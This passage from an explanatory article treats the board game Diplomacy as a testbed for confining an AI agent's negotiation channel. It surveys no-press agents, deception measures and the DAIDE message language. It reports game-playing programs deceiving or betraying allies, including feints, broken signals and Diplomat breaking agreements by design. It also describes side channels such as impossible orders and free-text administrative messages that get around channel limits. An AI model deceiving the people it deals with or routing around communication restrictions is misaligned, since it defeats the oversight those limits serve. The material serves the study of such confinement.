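# Restricted communication in the game of Diplomacy as a way of confining an AI agent's negotiation channel

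## The game, its negotiation phase and what a communication rule restricts

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players that Allan B. Calhamer devised in 1954 and first sold in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power in the years before the First World War. Before every round of moves, the players talk, mostly privately in pairs, and promise each other help, but they don't have to keep those promises. Players call this communication press.

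Researchers have written programs to play Diplomacy since the 1980s and have run them under several different rules about what the programs may say to one another. Because these rules can change while the board, pieces and legal moves stay the same, the game is useful in AI safety for studying whether an agent deceives less, or does less damage, when its designers narrow the set of messages it can send. This set is the agent's negotiation channel. The messages and the orders the agent can give its units make up its action space, meaning everything it can do at a given moment.

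### How a turn works

The board divides Europe and its surroundings into 75 provinces of land and sea, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. A power may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each supply centre it controls. Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey start with three centres each and Russia with four, which leaves twelve unowned. A power wins when it controls 18 centres. The surviving players may also agree to a draw, and about 60 percent of the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected for *No Press Diplomacy* ended in one.

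A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and supply centres change hands only after the Fall turn. In the current official rulebook, from Renegade Game Studios (2023), each turn opens with negotiation, which lasts 30 minutes on the first turn and 15 minutes on later ones. Players may say anything they like, and nothing they say or agree in writing binds them. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all seven reveal their orders together. There are no dice, so the orders alone determine the next position. Even the standard game has a mild communication rule, which forbids talk while players write their orders and before they retreat beaten units or build new ones.

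A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water. All units are equally strong and a province has room for only one, so a unit needs support to dislodge another. The supporting unit gives up its own move and adds one to the strength of another unit's attack or defence. It must be able to reach the contested province itself, and its order must name the exact move it supports.

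Players may support one another's units, and they usually have to, because a power with three units and several neighbours leaves its own centres open if it attacks with everything it has. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) describes the game as built so that nobody can win without help from other players. Yet only one player can win outright, so the members of every alliance have a reason to end it at some point.

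### An attack that depends on a neighbour

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) explains support with an example that also shows how far a promise can be trusted. England has an army in Belgium and wants to take the Ruhr, where a German army stands. France has an army in Burgundy, which borders both provinces. England asks France for support, and France agrees.

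If France keeps its word, England's army attacks with a strength of two against one. It enters the Ruhr, and the German army has to retreat or leave the board.

Suppose France lied and ordered its army to hold instead. The attack now has a strength of one against a defence of one, so nothing moves. England has wasted a turn and shown Germany its plan.

France could also use the lie to attack. If it has a second army in Picardy, it can move the Burgundy army into Belgium with support from Picardy. England's army is still in Belgium because its move to the Ruhr failed, and it has no support against an attack with a strength of two. Other English units can't help it hold, because a unit ordered to move can receive support only for that move. England loses Belgium because it believed France and ordered its army to leave.

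The plan can also fail if France orders the support but a German army in Munich attacks Burgundy. An attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the province against which the unit is giving support. England's army again stays where it is, and the board looks just as it would if France had only held. But everyone can now read the orders and see that France ordered the support and Germany cancelled it. England can therefore tell a broken promise from a kept one that failed, though it cannot tell from the orders what France intended while the two were talking.

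Players talk because a support order must exactly match the move it supports. France cannot reliably support an English move unless England describes it, and doing so reveals which province England is about to leave.

### Orders, policies and cheap talk

Working from 21,831 human games, Anthony and colleagues estimate that each turn has $10^{21}$ to $10^{64}$ legal joint actions, where a joint action is one complete set of orders from all seven players. On the first turn there are 22 units with roughly ten legal orders each, which gives about $10^{22}$ combinations. The median for a movement turn was $10^{45.8}$ and the largest was $10^{64.3}$. Many of these combinations lead to the same position, since a support order for a move that nobody makes has no effect. A single player with three units has only about a thousand combinations on the first turn. But at the average of 26 possible orders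 per unit that Paquette and colleagues give, a player with ten units has around $10^{14}$, compared with fewer than a hundred legal moves for a chess player.

None of these numbers depends on what the players may say, as long as promises do not bind. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, make the point strongly: with or without negotiation it is exactly the same game, apart from the players' ability to communicate. If $s$ is the current position and $a_1$ to $a_7$ are the seven players' orders, the next position is

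$$s' = T(s, a_1, \dots, a_7),$$

where $T$ stands for the rules that resolve the orders. Messages do not appear in the formula. They cost nothing, bind no one and affect the game only by changing what players choose, and game theorists call messages of this kind cheap talk. An agent that loses its negotiation channel keeps every order it had before. A binding contract is the exception among the communication rules, because it removes some orders from the choices of the players who sign it.

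An agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in a given position. A value function estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. In recent Diplomacy agents, both are usually neural networks trained on human games, on games the agent plays against copies of itself, or on both. Cheap talk works by changing the probabilities a policy gives to actions, so France's promise matters if it makes England more likely to order the attack on the Ruhr.

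With a value function, researchers can also put a price on a false promise. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, do this with three differences, which they name after the parts of a confidence trick. In the example, let $\hat a_E$ be the English attack that the two players discussed and $a_E$ the move England would otherwise have made. Let $\hat a_F$ be the support that France promised and $a_F$ the order France gives instead. Write $u_E$ and $u_F$ for the estimated future reward of each country. Then

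$$\text{bait} = u_E(\hat a_E, \hat a_F) - u_E(a_E, \hat a_F)$$

$$\text{switch} = u_E(\hat a_E, \hat a_F) - u_E(\hat a_E, a_F)$$

$$\text{edge} = u_F(\hat a_E, a_F) - u_F(a_E, a_F)$$

The bait is what England gains from the attack if France is honest. The switch is what England loses if it attacks and France is lying, and the edge is what France gains if the deception works. An offer that scores high on all three deserves suspicion but isn't proof of deception, since an honest ally may make a generous offer that would also be profitable to break.

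### Four communication rules and what they restrict

AI researchers have mainly used four communication rules. In no-press play, players send no messages and see only one another's orders. In fixed-vocabulary press, also called restricted press, players choose messages from a formal list of types, such as an offer of peace or a proposed order. Under the contract rule, which Kramár and colleagues designed at DeepMind, two players can agree to limit each of them to a stated subset of its legal actions next turn. Free-text press, or full press, allows any message in ordinary language. People normally play this form, and Meta built its agent Cicero for it.

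These differ in more than how much talk they allow. A communication rule can restrict at least four separate things.

A communication rule can restrict a player to certain messages. A program that can only pick messages from a list cannot flatter, threaten or plead unless the list includes messages that do so.

A communication rule can limit whose moves the messages may mention and how many turns ahead they may cover. In free text, England and France can plan three years of war and discuss Italy, whereas a contract of the kind Kramár and colleagues tested covers only the two players' own orders for a single turn.

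A rule also affects whether others can check afterwards that a player kept a promise. Orders become public under all four rules, so checking depends on how clearly the promise was stated. A contract lists the permitted actions, and anyone can see whether the order was among them. Promises in ordinary language are much harder to check. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), annotators translated 8,878 utterances from human games into a formal notation for moves and alliances. About half, 4,412, expressed no intention about a move. Only 598 contained everything needed to identify the action. The other 3,868 left something out, such as which unit would move or what the speaker was agreeing to. Players fill such gaps from the position on the board, but two players may fill them differently, and a player who wants to avoid a firm commitment can leave a gap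 on purpose.

Finally, a rule can enforce agreements. Standard Diplomacy does not force players to keep their promises. A contract is binding when either the game or the players' own programming prevents them from breaking it. Kramár and colleagues tested both binding and non-binding contracts.

| Rule | Messages a player can form | What they can be about | Can others check a promise afterwards? | What enforces it |
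|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-press | None | Nothing | There are no stated promises to check | Nothing |
| Fixed-vocabulary press | Those on a formal list | Whatever the list covers, typically peace, alliances and orders | Yes for a specific order, less surely for an alliance | Nothing |
| Contracts | Offers and acceptances | The two parties' own actions next turn | Yes, exactly | The agents' programming if the contract is binding, otherwise nothing in the rules |
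| Free-text press | Any sentence | Anything, including other players and distant turns | Only if the words identify an action | Nothing |

The table does not show who can see each message. Paquette and colleagues also describe public press, in which every player sees every message. This makes it harder to promise the same province to two players, but it does not restrict the players' vocabulary.

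Enforcement is the only column in which a rule applies to the orders themselves. The others concern the channel, and a designer can tighten one without tightening the rest. For example, a program limited to ten messages could still break every promise it makes with them, and two programs with free text could, in principle, end a long conversation with a binding contract.

### False statements, false promises and abandoned promises

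To compare how much players deceive under these rules, researchers need a measure of deception, and they have used different ones.

A false statement misrepresents the present or the past, as when a player reports a Turkish plot that does not exist or invents an excuse for last turn's attack. A promise the speaker intends to break misrepresents the speaker's own plans. The rulebook from Renegade Game Studios includes such a promise in a diagram about blocked moves. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay, and two German units get stuck behind it. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe a more damaging case, in which Italy falsely told France that it would send an army into Munich. France believed the lie and lost Burgundy to Germany and then Marseilles.

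A promise abandoned later is different again, because the speaker meant it when making it. In an example from Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then moves to Denmark to defend itself against France without telling England. England may be just as badly off as if Germany had planned this from the start, and the orders would look the same.

One way to count lies is to ask the speaker. Peskov and colleagues (2020) recorded twelve human games in which players marked each of their own messages as truthful or as a lie. Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or about one in twenty. When Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted these lies, 286 were about moves, 28 feigned trust or loyalty, 27 were false excuses and 24 withheld information, while more than half went into a class called "other". These labels can capture false statements and promises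 that the speaker already meant to break, but they miss promises that the speaker made sincerely and later abandoned. They also depend on players labeling their own lies honestly.

Another way is to compare what players say with what they order. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues count a broken commitment whenever a player commits to an action but leaves it out of their final orders. This measure includes both kinds of broken promise, as well as mistakes in writing orders, but it misses every false statement about the past or about a third player. Kramár and colleagues also judge by actions alone, so an agent breaks a contract if it acts outside the agreed subset, regardless of what it was computing when it agreed.

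Niculae and colleagues define betrayal by players' actions alone. It occurs when an established friendship, with repeated acts of support in both directions, ends in at least two hostile acts. A player could therefore betray an ally without having told a single lie. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues observe that some top players also deceive on purpose while never saying anything untrue, so counting lies or broken promises would miss this kind of deception.

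A low rate of broken contracts and a low rate of self-reported lies are therefore different findings, and changing the communication rule can reduce one kind of deception without reducing another. For example, if a fixed vocabulary has no message for reporting what Turkey said, players can't use it to misreport Turkey's words, but France can still propose to support the attack on the Ruhr and then order its army to hold.

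## Play without any messages

No-press play removes the negotiation channel, so players can cooperate or deceive each other only through their orders. Paquette and colleagues chose it so that their program could learn the game before it had to learn language, and several later teams built on their work. In 2020 Anthony and colleagues still described no-press programs as far weaker than people. In 2022 a program came first in a tournament against human players, some of them experts.

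### Learning from human games

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, a neural network that imitates human players. They assembled 156,468 human games to train it, of which only 33,279 were no-press games. In most of the others the players had talked, but the collection leaves out their messages. The network takes in the board and the orders from the last movement turn, which hold clues about who is allied with whom. It then gives a probability to each possible order, one unit at a time. On games held out of training, it picked the same order as the human player for 61.3 percent of units when it could see that player's orders for the earlier units. It matched a power's complete set of orders 23.5 percent of the time.

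To compare two programs, researchers usually give one power to one program and the other six powers to copies of its rival. If the two are equally strong, the lone program should average one seventh of the points, or 14.3 percent. DipNet won 28.9 percent of its games outright against six copies of Albert, the best of the earlier programs, which followed hand-written rules. Albert won 5.8 percent of its games against six copies of DipNet.

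Paquette and colleagues then had DipNet play against copies of itself and rewarded it for capturing supply centres and for winning. This kind of training, reinforcement learning through self-play, had produced very strong programs for chess and Go, but it did not improve DipNet's overall rating.

### Choosing orders by search

Anthony and colleagues got much more out of self-play by changing how the program picks its orders. Their method, sampled best response, looks for orders that do well against what the other players are likely to do. In the earlier Ruhr example, if England and France couldn't talk, England would look for orders that do well against France's likely moves.

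1. The program draws some complete sets of English orders from a policy. One might attack the Ruhr and another might keep the army in Belgium.
2. It draws several sets of orders for the other six powers, also from a policy. In some of them France supports the attack on the Ruhr, and in others it doesn't.
3. It resolves every English candidate against every sampled set of foreign orders, scores the resulting positions with its value function, and averages the scores for each candidate.
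4. It chooses the candidate with the highest average.

If $c$ is a candidate, $b_1$ to $b_B$ are the sampled orders of the other powers, $T$ is the rule that resolves orders and $v_E$ is England's estimated chance of winning, the average is

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} v_E\big(T(s, c, b_k)\big).$$

Suppose France supports the attack in three samples out of four, and that England's chance of winning is 0.20 with the support and 0.12 without it. England's average chance of winning if it attacks is then 0.18. If the average for staying in Belgium is 0.16, England attacks. Because France can't send a promise, England estimates its chance of getting help entirely from how players have behaved in similar positions.

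The method is approximate because it looks only one turn ahead and covers only the orders it samples. It tests every candidate against the same sampled orders from the other powers, so that a lucky draw can't favour one candidate.

Anthony and colleagues developed a method called best response policy iteration. They started from a policy that imitated people and used sampled best response to play many games. They then trained a new network to predict the chosen orders and the results, and repeated the cycle. In their strongest version, the other players' orders came from randomly chosen earlier networks, so the program did not adapt only to its latest version. A single copy averaged 19.4 percent against six DipNets, while a single DipNet averaged 0.8 percent against six copies of it. The team could still build opponents that exploited its programs, and the best of these opponents won 48 percent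 of the time. DeepMind researchers later added contracts to agents of this family.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes SearchBot, a program that searches during the game itself. SearchBot uses a policy that imitates people to list the most likely sets of orders for each of the seven powers. It then runs regret matching, an algorithm already used in poker. In each round, the algorithm picks a set of orders for every power from that power's list, works out how much better each alternative would have done, and makes the better ones more likely in the next round. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the choices come close to an equilibrium, where no power can gain much by changing its own orders alone. Unlike sampled best response, which holds the other players' policies fixed, this method lets all seven powers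 adjust to one another.

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, with an average score of 26.6 percent. It ranked 17th among 901 no-press players, although the team repaired and improved it during the three months of play. Gray and colleagues also asked the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in DipNet and SearchBot by playing repeatedly against six copies of one program. They averaged 39.1 percent against DipNet and 5.7 percent against SearchBot, and scored points against SearchBot only when playing as France.

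Its most serious weakness was cooperation. When one power is close to winning, the others usually have to stop fighting and block it, but SearchBot sometimes went on attacking the players it needed. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed seven of its games, blamed it for another player's win in one of them. Gray and colleagues suggest several causes, including that the short list may omit the orders that would have saved the game, and that a network that sees only the board and the latest orders may be poor at predicting how players will respond to an attack.

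### Why self-play fails with seven players

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. It started with random play and learned by playing against itself. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria on the usual map. It averaged 87 percent over 26 games, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for chance.

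The seven-player results were very different. A lone DORA averaged 11.0 percent against six SearchBots, which is below an even share, yet a lone SearchBot averaged only 1.1 percent against six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained a second DORA the same way from a different random start. When one copy of either DORA played six copies of the other, it scored 7.5 percent in one matchup and 3.2 percent in the reverse. DORA therefore did poorly even against a group of players trained by its own method, so its lack of exposure to human play was not the only problem.

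In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent. Self-play can find such a strategy without any information about the opponent. In Diplomacy, which has seven players, an equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee. Players also need one another's help, which works only if their orders match.

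Suppose England has an army in Belgium, France has one in Burgundy, and both want to drive the German army out of the Ruhr. Either can attack with the other's support.

| | France supports England's attack | France attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **England attacks** | England takes the Ruhr | Both attacks fail |
| **England supports France's attack** | Nobody attacks | France takes the Ruhr |

If players always let England attack in this position, neither country gains by switching alone. The same is true if they always let France attack, so self-play can settle on either custom. But a player who learned one will keep failing among players who learned the other. A game has many such choices, so two programs that each play very well among their own copies can still play very badly together.

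England and France could settle the matter in one sentence if they could send messages. Otherwise they need a shared custom, and a program that has played only against itself has learned only its own customs. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this with language in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, arguing that a program that learned to converse entirely by self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

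Training on human games helps, but self-play can then move a program away from how humans play. In the 2021 experiments, a program that began with networks trained on human games and then trained through self-play averaged a score of 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, but only 3.2 percent against six DORAs.

### Diplodocus and the penalty for unusual play

The 2022 team's program, Diplodocus, uses human games throughout training, where earlier programs had mostly used them as a starting point. During its search, each player tries to maximise

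$$\tilde u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ are the other players' policies, $u_i$ is the expected score and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from $\tau_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

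The best compromise gives each set of orders a weight of $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, but B is worth two percentage points more. The player then chooses B 12 percent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, 45 percent with $\lambda = 0.01$, and almost always with $\lambda = 0.001$.

Diplodocus draws $\lambda$ from a range of values for each player during its search, because some people follow custom more closely than others. It then uses a very low value for its own orders, so it plans for opponents with human habits but is fairly free to depart from them itself. Bakhtin and colleagues found that programs trained without the penalty became worse at predicting human moves as self-play went on. Diplodocus-High, the version with the stronger penalty, got much better at the game and still predicted human moves accurately.

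The team tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that a program was present but not which power it controlled. Four programs played 50 games each: Diplodocus-High; Diplodocus-Low, which was trained with a weaker penalty; DORA; and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against a policy imitating people. Players had five minutes per turn. To keep games to a few hours, each could end at random at the start of any year from 1909. The organisers paid people by the hour so that nobody could earn more by colluding.

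If nobody won outright, a player with $C_i$ supply centres scored $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$. The table gives some of the results, with ranks among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank by Elo rating | Average score, with standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
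| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. A contractor also ended some of the first 80 or so games earlier than planned. But Diplodocus still did at least as well as the experts in this group. An agent with no negotiation channel can therefore be a very strong player, at least when nobody else can talk either.

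In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached a high standard of play with a large language model. Their program reads a description of the board and chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already chosen. They trained it to approximate the choices of a search that, like Diplodocus's, stays close to human play. They estimate that this took 1.5 percent of the data used for Cicero, Meta's agent for free-text play.

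In no-press games among a mixed group of programs, DipLLM averaged 23.0 percent and Cicero 20.8 percent. Neither used search during play. Special training accounted for most of DipLLM's improvement over its underlying language model. Without that training, and choosing all its orders at once, the model scored 0.2 percent against six DipNets, compared with 29.4 percent for DipLLM. Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs, so its scores don't show how well it would fit in with people. Other researchers have compared language models with and without messages.

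### Signalling through moves

A player who can't send messages can still communicate through orders, which the other players see. Paquette and colleagues list several examples. Supporting a neighbour's unit without being asked can propose an alliance, and supporting a move the neighbour hasn't ordered can suggest that move for the next turn. Placing units where they can attack signals war. Players also propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

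Pulling units back from a border means the opposite of massing them there. In the first autumn, BRBot, playing as Russia, moved an army from Warsaw back to Moscow, away from Germany and Austria. An expert who reviewed BRBot's games for Bakhtin and colleagues called this move exceptional.

The choice of new units can be a signal too. In a game that Goff reviewed, SearchBot played Russia and appeared to signal an alliance with Turkey successfully, which he found impressive for a program. Later it built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. Goff thought an army would have been more useful there and would not have warned Turkey.

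Some game servers unintentionally provide another channel by letting players submit impossible orders, which have no effect on the board but which everyone can read. In an example from Paquette and colleagues, Russia orders its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, to suggest that France attack England. Neither St Petersburg nor Paris borders London, so the order can only be a message. Paquette and colleagues built their own game engine to rule out invalid orders. A designer who wants to close an agent's negotiation channel has to check for such side channels as well as switch off the chat.

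Signals made with valid orders differ from ordinary messages in three ways. The sender usually gives something up, since a unit that supports a neighbour for show cannot move that turn. The signals are public, so France can't secretly make opposite proposals to England and Germany. And players see one another's orders only after the turn is over, so a signal can help prepare cooperation for the next turn but can't arrange it for the current one.

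Paquette and colleagues measured how much powers still cooperate without messages by counting how many support orders went to another power's unit, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them. The last column below is the product of the two figures.

| Games | Supports given to another power | Share of those that were effective | Effective foreign supports, as a share of all supports |
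|---|---|---|---|
| People, no-press | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| People, public messages | 11.8% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

People supported one another about as often without private messages as with them, but the support was three times as likely to matter when they could send messages. Paquette and colleagues take this as evidence that talk makes cooperation more effective. People chose which kind of game to join, though, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Some of the ineffective supports in no-press games may also have worked as signals. A player who supports a unit that nobody is attacking changes nothing on the board but may gain an ally.

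Self-play made DipNet support other powers more often but less effectively. As with DORA, training against copies of itself did not teach it to coordinate well with others.

Experts disagreed about how well the later programs cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues gave three experts games from the tournament, seven per program, without identifying the programs. One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low, another as very strong and the third as good. Each expert saw different games, which may explain part of the disagreement, so the evidence about cooperation is much weaker than the evidence about playing strength. But all three chose one of the two Diplodocus versions as the program they would most like to work with. They were harsher about DORA, which one expert said tended to annoy many players at once.

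A signal works only if both sides read it the same way. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, commenting on Diplodocus's unusual play, explains that players often see entering one of Austria's home centres as an act of war. A program that has not learned this custom could start a war with a move it chose for some other reason. Zijlstra also found that Diplodocus's play changed his own.

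### Feints and surprise attacks

Xu and colleagues describe a game in which DipLLM, playing England, was in a standoff with Cicero, playing France. English armies in Burgundy and Picardy kept the French units busy while English fleets attacked the weakly defended Mid-Atlantic. England then took Spain, surrounded France and within a few turns held all of its territory. The researchers call this an effective use of deception.

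England's play does not fit any of the three kinds of deception defined earlier. England made no false statement about the board and no promise that it could break or abandon. France could see every English unit, and the armies in Burgundy and Picardy could in fact attack.

A wider definition that covers any action meant to create a false belief would also be reasonable, and it would normally include a human general's feint. Even then, the moves alone don't show that DipLLM chose them because France would misread them. An attack on two fronts may have been the best option available, and France may have defended the wrong front.

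Signals with an accepted meaning are closer to promises. Suppose Russia withdraws its army from Warsaw, Germany takes this as an offer of peace and sends its eastern units west, and Russia then returns and attacks. Russia may have planned this from the start, in which case the withdrawal was in effect a promise it intended to break, or it may have made a sincere offer and changed its mind after seeing the German border empty. The orders are the same in both cases, and there are no messages to check for evidence of a plan. Russia can also deny having offered anything, since an army may leave Warsaw for many reasons.

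One expert noticed something similar in BRBot, which sent friendly signals to every other power at once and still attacked when it had an opportunity, which he thought looked "a little duplicitous". He also complained that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and lost the trust its signals had earned. Such behaviour is likely in programs that run a new search each turn and have no rule for honouring earlier signals, so their broken signals look more like abandoned promises than planned lies. Training could still favour signals that get neighbours to lower their guard, even if the program never stores a plan to betray anyone.

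Of all the kinds of deception, no-press play comes closest to eliminating false statements about other players, because players cannot use a valid order to report a plot or offer an excuse.

Niculae and colleagues define betrayal by actions alone, so it remains fully possible without messages. Diplomacy players call a sudden attack on an ally a "stab". Goff praised SearchBot's timing in one game it played as Austria: "the stab comes immediately and appropriately".

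## Negotiation in a fixed vocabulary

In the earlier example, England and France failed to take the Ruhr because neither could tell the other which of them should attack. One short message would settle this, and a fixed vocabulary lets players send that message and few others. The designer of the vocabulary lists the types of message a player may send and gives each type a form that a program can read. Programmers adopted fixed vocabularies because their programs could not follow ordinary conversation. Several of these programmers also wrote programs that lie.

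### Diplomat

*Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* (Kraus and Lehmann, 1988) describes one of the first programs to negotiate in Diplomacy. Diplomat had to choose its own intermediate goals and then either explain them to possible allies or hide them. *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* (Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann, 1989) describes how the program handled offers. By then, three programmers had worked on Diplomat for three years.

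Its language allowed declarations, questions, suggestions and answers, all made up of simple sentences about the game. In one sample, England suggests to France that they agree to cooperate against Germany. In another, Turkey tells Russia that Russia seems to be strong, that Turkey will attack Serbia, that Russia will help, and that the Russian army in Warsaw will move to Galicia. Only the last of Turkey's statements names an exact order. The first is an opinion that no order could confirm or refute, so even this early language allowed some flattery.

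*Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) lists Diplomat's five parts as a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters, and Intelligence. Choosing a partner was a separate problem from judging an offer. The program examined relations among the other players to find coalitions that might threaten it. It also used each player's actions and messages to estimate that player's loyalty and willingness to take risks.

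When an offer arrived, Diplomat first filled in any missing details. If the offer was general, such as an alliance against Germany, Diplomat applied quick rules of thumb and kept negotiating if there was some chance of profit. If the offer was detailed, Diplomat looked for a strategy that fitted it. A strategy listed actions, the purpose of each, and the expected gain or loss. It had to include every specific action in the offer, none that the offer ruled out, and at least one order to carry out each general aim.

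Suppose Diplomat is playing France, and England asks for help entering the Ruhr. A plan fits this request if the army in Burgundy supports England's attack rather than holding. Diplomat would estimate the plan's value to itself and England, and compare it with its other plans. It could then accept, refuse, ask for more details or propose something better. Kraus and colleagues report that it successfully evaluated more than 70 percent of the suggestions it received and asked for more details about the rest.

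Neither the rules nor its programming made Diplomat keep its agreements. Its programmers could set its "personality", which included aggressiveness, willingness to take chances and loyalty, and could change it during a game. Kraus and colleagues say that it broke agreements as human players do. They also examined 63 agreements it had signed and found that in 92 percent of cases it correctly predicted whether the ally intended to keep the agreement. But a program that always predicted loyalty would also score well if most of its allies were loyal.

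The team tested Diplomat over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced player. At two movement seasons a year, that is 50 game years, or only a handful of full games. Many of its human opponents did not guess which power it was playing. The formal language may have made it harder to identify, since a program is much easier to recognise in open conversation.

### The DAIDE language and its levels

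Diplomat ran on its own software, so other programmers could not easily enter a rival bot. According to the web page Diplomacy AI - Albert's *DAIDE*, a group of programmers began building a shared environment, the Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), in January 2002. David Norman wrote a server for it and a program that let people play, so games could include bots, people or both.

DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax* (2010) divides the language into fifteen levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. A message consists of brackets and three-letter codes called tokens.

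| Level | What it adds | A sentence that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond orders and the running of the game | None |
| 10 | Peace and alliances | Let us ally against Germany. |
| 20 | Order proposals | Support my attack on the Ruhr. |
| 30 | Arrangements with several parts | I support your army and you support mine. |
| 40 | Division of supply centres | You take Belgium and I take Holland. |
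| 50 | Nested arrangements | I take any two of Norway, Denmark and Sweden. |
| 60 | Queries and insistence | Are you allied with Italy? |
| 70 | Requests for suggestions | How should we attack Munich? |
| 80 | Accusations | Explain your moves, given what you told me. |
| 90 | Future turns | Stay out of the Channel in Spring 1903. |
| 100 | Conditionals | If Russia builds a fleet, support me against it. |
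| 110 | Puppets and favours | Support me now and I owe you. |
| 120 | Forwarded messages | Germany sent me this message. |
| 130 | Explanations | Why do you think Turkey will attack? |
| 8000 | Free text | Anything |

The server announces the level when a game starts and checks every message against it. If England sends France a message containing a token from a higher level, the server marks the error and returns the message to England instead of delivering it. The check runs outside the players' programs, so a bot cannot get around the limit by changing its own code.

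However, players can also send free text to everyone in administrative messages, which are meant for announcements such as a lost connection. Under DAIDE, players should not negotiate through these messages, but only that instruction prevents it unless the operator configures the server to refuse them. The operator can also let a game accept impossible orders, which reopens the side channel that Paquette and colleagues closed in their own engine.

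Few programs reached the higher levels. Jason van Hal's Albert, which DipNet later beat, reached level 30. *DipBlue* (Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, 2015) calls it by far the best DAIDE bot and the only one available at that level. The higher levels are therefore better evidence of what a formal language can express than of how programs behave when they use it.

### One exchange about the Ruhr

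Suppose England and France are playing at level 20 and face the same position around the Ruhr as before. England begins by proposing peace:

`SND (FRA) (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA)))`

SND sends a message, PRP marks a proposal and PCE means peace. In English, England tells France, "I propose peace between our two countries." France accepts by putting England's message inside a YES:

`SND (ENG) (YES (PRP (PCE (ENG FRA))))`

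The peace has no end date. England now asks for support, using XDO, the token for an arrangement that someone will give a particular order:

`SND (FRA) (PRP (XDO ((FRA AMY BUR) SUP (ENG AMY BEL) MTO RUH)))`

This means, "I propose that the French army in Burgundy support the English army in Belgium in its move to the Ruhr." France agrees in the same way as before:

`SND (ENG) (YES (PRP (XDO ((FRA AMY BUR) SUP (ENG AMY BEL) MTO RUH))))`

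France would like something in return and proposes a demilitarised zone in the English Channel, which both countries would have to leave and stay out of:

`SND (ENG) (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH)))`

England wants to keep a fleet there and refuses:

`SND (FRA) (REJ (PRP (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))))`

England could also have answered with BWX, which means that the matter is none of France's business. But England can't accept the zone for one year only, because a reply should repeat the original message exactly. It would have to reject the proposal and make a new one, and a proposal with dates needs level 90. France also can't make its support depend on England's agreement about the Channel. It would have to join the two arrangements with AND, which becomes available at level 30.

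Other ordinary sentences are missing. At level 20, England cannot say that it fears a German landing, remind France of past favours or ask what France thinks Italy will do. At level 60, a player can say that it expects a particular attack. At level 130, it can ask why someone made a proposal, but even then it can't ask why someone rejected one. The only apology is SRY, at level 80, and it answers a demand to explain one's moves. At any level below free text, a player can't say "I'm furious with you" or blame a missed promise on a busy day at work.

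Players can still make simple threats. Level 60 has INS, a proposal that implies worse relations if the other player refuses. At level 100 a player can attach a condition to it, so England could in effect tell France that if it has built a fleet in Brest, it must leave the Channel or risk a quarrel.

### What the vocabulary removes, and the false "yes"

The clearest gain from a fixed vocabulary is precision about orders. Few of the human utterances that Wongkamjan and colleagues studied fully identified an action, but the server rejects a DAIDE order proposal unless it names the unit, its location and what it should do.

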